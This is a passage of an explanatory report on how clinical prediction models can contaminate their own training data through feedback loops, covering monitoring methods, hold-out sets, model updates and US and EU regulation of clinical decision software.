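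For example, suppose a model gives every patient in a series a 20% risk. Each patient who has the outcome adds 0.8 to the total, and each patient who does not subtracts 0.2. While the model is right, the total wanders around zero. If the true risk rises to 30%, the total climbs by an average of 0.1 per patient and reaches about 20 after 200 patients, whereas chance alone would seldom take it beyond 11. The published method, which is more elaborate, considers every possible starting date for the change and uses simulation to keep the probability of a false alarm at a chosen level.

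Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, which would distort an overall error rate. The chart avoids this by comparing predictions with outcomes among patients with similar scores. This works only if doctors do not pick out the sicker of those patients for treatment, or do so to the same extent throughout.

The method also needs some high-risk patients to remain untreated. If doctors treat everyone with a score above 50%, there are no data to show whether those scores are still right. In a simulation where the model went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, the more clinicians trusted the model, the longer the chart took to detect the problem. Retraining can also delay the alarm. The delay does no harm if retraining has already fixed a small fault. After a large change in the simulation, retraining reacted too slowly to delay the alarm much.

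Feng and colleagues also applied the chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. They trained the model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring in December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. The alarm alone was not enough to identify the cause, because the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and COVID-19 infection may have affected patients' health.

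The team continually retrained a second version and monitored it from October 2020, and no alarm went off. Its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, still little better than chance, but a chart that tracks calibration does not show whether a model was useful to begin with.

Hospitals also have to decide what such a chart should track. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compared six monitoring procedures on a simulated model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors could respond to a prediction by booking a follow-up appointment after five days. Three of the procedures used ordinary records, and three used data in which these appointments were assigned partly at random.

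A seventh, naive procedure used the recorded accuracy without adjusting it. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the model went wrong for all patients, but this was partly because the recorded positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors began to act on the model. In other cases it was among the slowest.

Doctors booked appointments less often than not, so randomising them produced more data on patients with an appointment and less on patients without one. This sped up detection when the fault affected predictions for patients with an appointment and slowed it down when the fault affected predictions for the others. The most sensitive procedures checked whether the model was overconfident in any group of patients. They worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomised ones, so a hospital might not need to randomise, as long as its records contain the main reasons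 for doctors' decisions. However, their results are harder to interpret than a familiar figure such as the share of alerts that are correct.

### Modelling the treatment or dropping cases

A developer could instead include the treatment among the model's inputs. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make matters worse. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so an ordinary model learns that treatment signals danger and raises the predicted risk for patients whom the treatment has just made safer. The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor and was open to the same problem.

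Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer models that estimate what would happen to a patient with and without the treatment. Building such a model requires either large trials with detailed patient data or records that include every important reason for treating. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any health system yet records enough, since a doctor who decides to operate after seeing a risk score rarely notes how much the score influenced the decision.

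Another option is to drop records that the model may have contaminated, but nobody can tell which ones it did. If a flagged patient stayed well, either the alert was false or the care that followed it worked. In the table of 1,000 patients near the start, an early-warning system flagged 40 of the 50 patients who developed sepsis and 95 who did not. If the hospital dropped the 95 in case treatment had prevented sepsis in some of them, every flagged patient left in the data would have sepsis, and the next model would greatly overestimate the risk for similar patients. Dropping all 135 flagged patients avoids this bias but discards 80% of the sepsis cases, leaving the next model to be trained on only the 10 that the first one missed.

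Keeping more old data slowed the feedback loop in Adam and colleagues' simulations, and may be a better choice than dropping new data. If contamination reduces accuracy as little as Colacci and colleagues estimated for CHARTwatch, throwing away most of the cases could easily do more damage than the contamination.

Medication-error models are easier to check and update, because a pharmacist can judge an order without waiting to see what happens to the patient. If the alert log keeps each order as the doctor first wrote it, a pharmacist can label a random sample of the originals, including those the doctor corrected after an alert, without any alerts being withheld. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders for patients with failing kidneys, reviewing all the originals would recover the 80 errors that disappeared from the records and bring the estimated risk from 2% back to 10%. The pharmacist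 should not know which orders the software flagged, since that could influence the verdict.

### Is it ethical to withhold a useful score?

The main objection to hold-out sets is that they deny some patients a benefit for the sake of others. Clinical trials usually avoid this objection because experts are unsure which treatment is better, a state called equipoise. Chislett and colleagues argue that a hold-out set cannot rely on equipoise once a model has proved useful. If the model helps, the hospital is withholding something useful from patients in the hold-out set, and if it doesn't, the hospital should stop using it.

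They defend hold-out sets on other grounds. A model that learns from altered records may give everyone less accurate scores, and that harm can build up as long as the hospital keeps updating it. Not updating the model is harmful too, because medicine changes. They conclude that a hospital has to compare the harms in each case, since every option exposes somebody to harm.

Another reply is that without a comparison group, which a random hold-out set provides, nobody can know whether the model benefits patients. This argument is strong for most of the models described so far, since few have been through a randomised trial. It is weaker for a system such as CONCERN, which has been through one, but that trial tested one version in particular hospitals, and its result may not hold for a version retrained several years later.

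CONCERN's figures also show how much harm a hold-out set could do. If the system really prevents about one death for every 250 patients, a hold-out set of 2,500 patients would lead to about 10 extra deaths, and the next model would have only about 24 deaths in total to learn from. When a model saves more lives, its ordinary records become more misleading and a hold-out set becomes harder to justify.

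Chislett and colleagues contrast two real models. SPARRA estimates a Scottish patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors can look up the scores, which are only one of many things they consider. The danger is seldom immediate, so the researchers think a hold-out set could be acceptable, possibly without individual consent. The Epic Sepsis Model's patients are very ill, and minutes may matter. The researchers therefore say a hold-out set would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", even if the patients agreed.

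That conclusion holds only if the sepsis alerts help. The first version performed so badly in the Michigan test that hiding its alerts from some doctors might have done patients little harm. Settling the question therefore requires evidence about the model as well as about the severity of the illness.

Hospitals can avoid part of the dispute by introducing a model to wards or clinics in random order. Researchers in Wales did this with a model that predicts emergency admissions. They all eventually get the model, and those still waiting provide a comparison. But this method supplies uncontaminated records only once, so it doesn't help with later updates.

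Consent is also a problem. Patients in an emergency may be too ill to give it freely, but including people without asking could damage their trust in the health service if they found out.

### When an update changes who gets an alert

Even an update trained on perfect data can lead to mistakes, because clinicians have learned when to rely on the old version. A nurse who knows that the software is good at spotting sepsis in older patients might keep relying on it for those patients after an update that makes it more accurate overall but less accurate for them.

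Researchers measure this with rank-based compatibility. They take pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not, and calculate

$$C=P(\text{new model ranks the pair correctly}\mid\text{old model did})$$

A new model that copied the old one would have a perfect score of 1 without correcting any mistakes. Siddappa and colleagues therefore also report the share of the old model's wrongly ordered pairs that the new model orders correctly.

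Their simulated update, which added laboratory results to a model of hospital admission, ranked untested patients lower for the reasons described earlier. It also changed their order relative to one another, although it had no new measurements for them. Among pairs in which neither patient had results, the update reversed 5.7% of the old model's correct rankings, compared with 4.0% after retraining on the old inputs. Older patients were more likely to have had tests, so the results accounted for some of the risk that the old model had predicted from age. The weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41, and for patients without results, no other input made up for the reduction.

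Training the update to agree with the old model helped only partly, catching 11.3% of the admitted patients who had no results, compared with 4.2% for the plain update and 18.8% after ordinary retraining. Another version kept the old ranking of untested patients unchanged but caught only 7.3% of those admitted, because patients with results moved above them in the overall ranking. The separate threshold for untested patients worked much better, but it caught 11.7% of the Black patients in this group, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining. A hospital would therefore need to check such a fix within smaller groups as well.

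Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, studied updates that add no new kind of data. They used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would have repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided the records into six batches by date and compared four policies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch, retraining on all records so far, and retraining on a random sample of them.

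The last two policies gave average AUCs of 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the other two. Retraining on the latest batch also tended to produce larger differences between groups of patients. Adam and colleagues found that relying on the newest data makes a feedback loop worse, which is another reason to avoid this.

Up to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk from one version of the model to the next. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of children from lower-income families and 3.6% of those from higher-income families. With about 500 participants, that gap is only a handful of children, and a model with an AUC of 0.65 often can't reliably classify a patient as high or low risk. More importantly, average accuracy did not always reveal the instability.

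A hospital can count such changes before an update goes live by running both versions on the same patients and listing those who would gain or lose an alert. Unlike compatibility, this count doesn't depend on outcomes, so a feedback loop cannot distort it. Compatibility can mislead when the old model's alerts saved a patient. The records show no bad outcome, so a new model that gives similar patients low scores will seem to have corrected a mistake. Clinicians who look through the list may recognise these patients. Neither study tested how clinicians react when a patient's risk changes overnight for no visible reason.

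### Tagging records that software has influenced

Most of these methods would work better if the record showed where software played a part. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) proposes tagging every entry that began as an AI suggestion. The tag would record the model's version, its confidence, and whether the clinician changed the suggestion. A dashboard would track the share of tagged entries in the data reserved for training. If the share passed a limit, automatic retraining would stop until someone checked whether the software was reinforcing its own errors.

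Stummer has not tested this proposal and knows of no hospital that uses such a system. The suggested limit of 15% is a starting point that is not based on data. Tagging would also require changes to record software, which may not make the necessary information available, and clinicians might see tagging as surveillance of their judgement.

A single limit could also be misleading. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, a kidney model raised another model's false positive rate by changing the labels of fewer than 2% of the deaths. A 15% limit would not have stopped that retraining. But MedGuard's suggested diagnoses might push a clinic well past 15% even if nearly all were correct. A hospital would learn more from checking a random sample of tagged entries than from counting them.

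Tags on accepted suggestions would also miss much of the software's influence. When a doctor withdraws an order after an alert, there may be no entry to tag, and when a doctor relies on the absence of an alert, nothing marks the decision as unusual. To capture these cases, the hospital would need to log every score and alert, including those nobody saw or followed, along with the order as the doctor first entered it.

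## Who oversees these systems, and what do the rules require?

A log of every score and alert is useful only if someone reads it and can act on it. Five parties share that work, and each has a different view of the software.

| | Can see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, code and test results | A release or an update |
| Record-system vendor | Scores and alerts at all its customers, if it collects them | The tool, at every hospital at once |
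| Hospital committee | Local patients, outcomes and overrides | The purchase, or use in its own hospital |
| Clinician | The patient | One decision |
| Regulator | What developers submit, and reports of harm | The sale of a medical device |

Checking whether a model has contaminated its own labels requires combining the alert log and the patients' outcomes, which the hospital usually has, with the list of records used for retraining, which the developer usually has. Clinicians are the last safeguard for each patient, but they often follow wrong advice, and no clinician sees enough cases to notice a slow change in a model.

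### Which software is a medical device in the United States?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is FDA's current guidance on which software is excluded. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram. It must work from medical information, such as the patient's record or published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, so tools for patients are generally devices. Finally, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations" (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026) and not rely primarily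 on the software.

A written limit on furosemide doses meets these criteria easily, because the prescriber can see both the limit and the patient's weight. The learned model from Kyushu is a harder case because its score is a weighted sum over past prescriptions. A doctor could review the score only if the software also displayed something understandable, such as the doses similar patients received.

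A sepsis alert is more likely to count as a medical device because a doctor who has to act within minutes has little time to review it. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight. The line has been less clear in practice, and Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review.

The January 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version. Critics of that version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions with no basis in the statute and held back useful software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it is unusual for the FDA to make more than minor changes without asking for public comment, as it did here. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

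The FDA's 2022 guidance favoured software that lists several options, on the theory that a list leaves the decision to the doctor. The agency now also tolerates software that recommends a single option if only one is clinically appropriate. The older preference had little experimental support, since the radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked lists were no better at rejecting a wrong first diagnosis.

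According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software excluded from the definition of a device is exempt from the FDA's device requirements both before and after it reaches the market. If such a tool begins to fail, its developer has no duty under device law to tell the agency.

Language models fit this scheme poorly because one model can answer almost any clinical question. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" of these models (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports lawyers' doubts about whether the agency has authority over software that performs a doctor's duties.

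### Updating a device without a new review

A developer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally needs another FDA review. Since December 2022, American law has allowed an exception for changes described in a predetermined change control plan, which the developer submits with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the developer can later make those changes without applying again.

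FDA guidance from December 2024 calls for a three-part plan for updating a system. The developer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The protocol includes the results a version must achieve. The developer does not release a version that fails its tests, and it goes back to the FDA with any significant change outside the plan.

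The choice of test data is critical. Suppose a developer promises to retrain its model every year and to release a new version only if its predictions match the latest year's outcomes. In the earlier toy rule with *k* = 1.5, the second model predicts 16 bad outcomes per 100 patients, which exactly matches the latest records. The model passes the test, but after the developer releases it, bad outcomes rise to 30 per 100 patients.

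A protocol that tested the new version on a hold-out set of patients without a score would stop this update, because 40 of every 100 such patients suffer the outcome and the new version predicts only 16. The FDA has its best chance to insist on such a test when it reviews the plan. Decision support outside the device definition needs no plan, and its developer can retrain it at any time.

### The end of the federal model card

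Until late 2026, another federal rule covered much of the software that the FDA does not. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes or a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

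ONC abolished both duties in its HTI-5 rule, released on 26 October 2026, but they remain in force until 28 December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC removed only 14 and revised seven, but still dropped the model card.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. The health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, so that figure does not show what the cards cost.

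Most public comments on this part of the rule opposed it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. In reply to ONC's first argument, some commenters said the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not doctors at the bedside. That is a good reply, and the argument about the FDA is weak too, because many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device rules. However, the cards existed for less than two years, and nobody seems to have shown that they led hospitals to choose better tools.

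A hospital can still demand the same facts in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and again with each update. It should also ask whether the training records came from hospitals already using an earlier version. A large hospital group has a fair chance of getting an answer, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device of at least class IIa. An independent certification organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. European device law covers more decision support than American law does, because it doesn't exempt software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

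The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. That includes most learned models for sepsis or prescribing. The Act doesn't cover software that follows only rules written by people, because it doesn't count such software as AI. The notified body checks that the system meets the AI requirements as part of its device assessment, so the developer doesn't need a separate approval.

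Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. It also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a modest goal, given that the doctors in Pakistan still followed planted errors just after completing an AI course. A developer might comply by including a warning in the manual. It would be more useful to test the system with clinicians, include some wrong advice, and publish how often they followed the wrong advice.

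Article 15 covers feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This clearly describes the self-fulfilling loop, in which a false alarm becomes a false label. It fits the self-defeating loop less well, because that loop starts with a correct warning that works.

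It is also unclear whether Article 15 covers the usual arrangement in hospitals, where the developer replaces a frozen model with a new version trained elsewhere. Article 10, on training data, helps fill this gap by requiring developers to examine their data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. A developer that retrains on records from its customers' wards would find it hard to argue that this requirement does not apply.

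Under the Act's version of a change control plan, changes to a system that keeps learning don't trigger a new assessment if the developer described them in the original one. This has the same weakness, since a notified body could approve a plan that tests each version on contaminated records. Hospitals must monitor the system's use, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a hospital that retrains every year and wants to trace which labels followed an alert.

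These duties do not yet apply to decision support that is a medical device. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that amendments delaying the high-risk rules are in force. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage.

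The amendments moved machinery into a group of products to which only parts of the Act apply directly, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar move for medical devices, so the details could change again. The Act also has a grace period that exempts systems already on the market before the deadline from most of the duties, unless their design changes significantly. A developer could therefore avoid the rules on feedback loops by leaving an old model unchanged, even if it badly needs an update.

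### Do hospitals check the models they use?

Many tools get little outside review, so much of the oversight falls to hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 79% used models from their record-system vendor. Only 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to have made these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger group or built their own models.

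ONC's figures for 2024 are better. About four in five hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating its accuracy, and a similar share reported monitoring it after launch. But the hospitals were describing their own practices, and a "yes" could mean anything from a silent trial on 200,000 visits to a brief look at the vendor's dashboard. Hospitals with the fewest data scientists are the most likely to skip a local check, and their patients may also differ most from those in the training data.

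Good monitoring can take little time once the tools exist. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how a Mayo Clinic team monitors Control Tower, a model that identifies inpatients who may need palliative care. Four people take month-long turns checking it every Monday and Thursday. A check takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong, but building the monitoring software took six months.

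The team mostly found faults in how data reached the model. A nightly database update ran late, a certificate expired, and a change to the tables of diagnosis codes broke a query. In one case, the recorded number of troponin tests, which detect heart damage, gradually fell because the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model didn't recognise. Doctors were still ordering the tests, and the team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old one. For serious faults, such as an input that is missing entirely, the team has a "red" stage at which it tells staff not to use the tool.

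These checks compare the model's inputs and scores with the training data because the team has no immediate record of who needed palliative care. The checks would probably not reveal a feedback loop. Control Tower learned to predict palliative care consultations, and the palliative care team uses its scores to look for patients. A high score can therefore lead to the consultation it predicted, while every chart on the dashboard looks normal.

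The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance on AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal governance, ask vendors how they tested a tool, check for bias, train staff, monitor quality after launch and report safety events confidentially. It is voluntary and doesn't provide the staff to do this work. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that health organisations have asked the federal government for help with governance and evaluating AI tools.

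### Reporting AI errors

A fault that is rare in each hospital may be obvious when many hospitals pool their reports. In August 2026 ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, extended its confidential problem-reporting network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) also gives results from ECRI's survey of 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety and risk. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether errors had occurred.

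The last figure may be the most important, because nobody can report an error they haven't recognised. Even recognised errors seldom reach a reporting system, as the Australian audits found for prescribing. If AI errors were reported as rarely as prescribing errors were in the children's hospitals, about 3 in every 1,000, a fault that caused 400 errors across 200 hospitals would produce about one report.

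That single report could still be valuable if it described the fault clearly enough for ECRI to warn the other 199 hospitals. Voluntary reports are good for discovering that a type of failure exists, but they can't show how common it is or, for the reasons given earlier, which product is safer. They are also badly suited to detecting feedback loops, because when a retrained model gives a patient too low a score, nothing alerts staff to the error and they have no incident to report.

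### Oversight in stages

A regulator could also let software act on its own and reduce supervision as it treats more patients. Suppose a state allowed an AI system to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they were made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

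If a share *r* of prescriptions is wrong and a physician checks *n* of them, the chance of seeing at least one wrong prescription is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

The table applies this to the three stages. It assumes one prescription per patient, a physician who recognises every error and a weekly sample of 20.

| Wrong prescriptions | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
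| 1 in 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2% |

The first stage would expose a badly designed system, and it is the only one in which the physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it. But 100 patients are too few to reveal rare dangers, and a physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may not read the next ten closely.

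The second stage adds enough cases to find errors that affect about one patient in 100. Because the patient already has the treatment, the review limits harm instead of preventing it. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, which a physician can usually tell the patient to stop using, but it would be much harder to justify for a blood thinner.

The weekly samples are best at detecting a sudden, common fault, such as one caused by a software update. They could take a year to reveal an error that affects one patient in 1,000. But because they are random, they include cases nobody thought were wrong.

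All three stages depend on what the physician can see. If the system never asked whether a patient was pregnant, which rules out some acne treatments, its summary might still look complete. Checking prescriptions also can't show whether the patients' skin improved, which takes weeks, or whether the system turned away people it should have treated. The patient count doesn't distinguish between versions of the system, so if the developer replaced the model after the 500th patient, the earlier approvals would be evidence about software no longer in use. A sensible rule would restart the first stage after any major update.

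### Does stricter review protect patients or delay useful updates?

Supporters of stricter review can cite the first Epic sepsis model, which was already in wide use when the Michigan test showed how many cases it missed. An outside reviewer could have asked for such a test before the model came into wide use. One vendor's mistake can affect many patients at once, and most hospitals can't repeat the Michigan team's work.

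Opponents of heavy review can point to the change of diagnosis codes in 2015, which made a model trained on the old codes almost useless. A hospital would have wanted the model repaired within days. Heavy review can also discourage companies from developing a tool, or lead them to design it around the legal definition of a device instead of what helps doctors.

Whether reviewing updates before release saves lives overall depends partly on how quickly hospitals would otherwise notice a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten updates each save five lives a month across all the hospitals that use a model, and that one in ten causes 20 deaths a month until somebody notices. A six-month review that catches every bad update also delays the good ones, which leads to an average of 0.9 × 5 × 6 = 27 deaths per update. If hospitals would otherwise take a year to notice a bad update,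 the review saves an average of 0.1 × 20 × 12 = 24 lives, so it does slightly more harm than good. It would save only 6 if they noticed within three months, and 48 if they took two years.

Review before release is therefore most important where monitoring after release is weakest. Medicare's experience with a different kind of AI suggests that monitoring after release can work when a public agency requires records. In its pilot of AI-assisted decisions on whether to cover treatments, the agency sent compliance demands to four of six vendors within three months, according to Nonalgorithmic. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. Some reversals may not have been software errors, since the software may have been meant to pass difficult requests to a person. Outsiders learned how often people changed the result only through records obtained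 in a lawsuit.

Feedback loops strengthen the case for reviewing updates because they can hide the harm that monitoring is supposed to find, but not every update warrants the same delay. When the Mayo team linked a new laboratory code to an old one, it could test the repair on stored records in an afternoon. Retraining a model on outcomes that its own alerts may have changed is riskier, and a reviewer should ask for results from a hold-out set or independently checked labels before the new version is used on patients.
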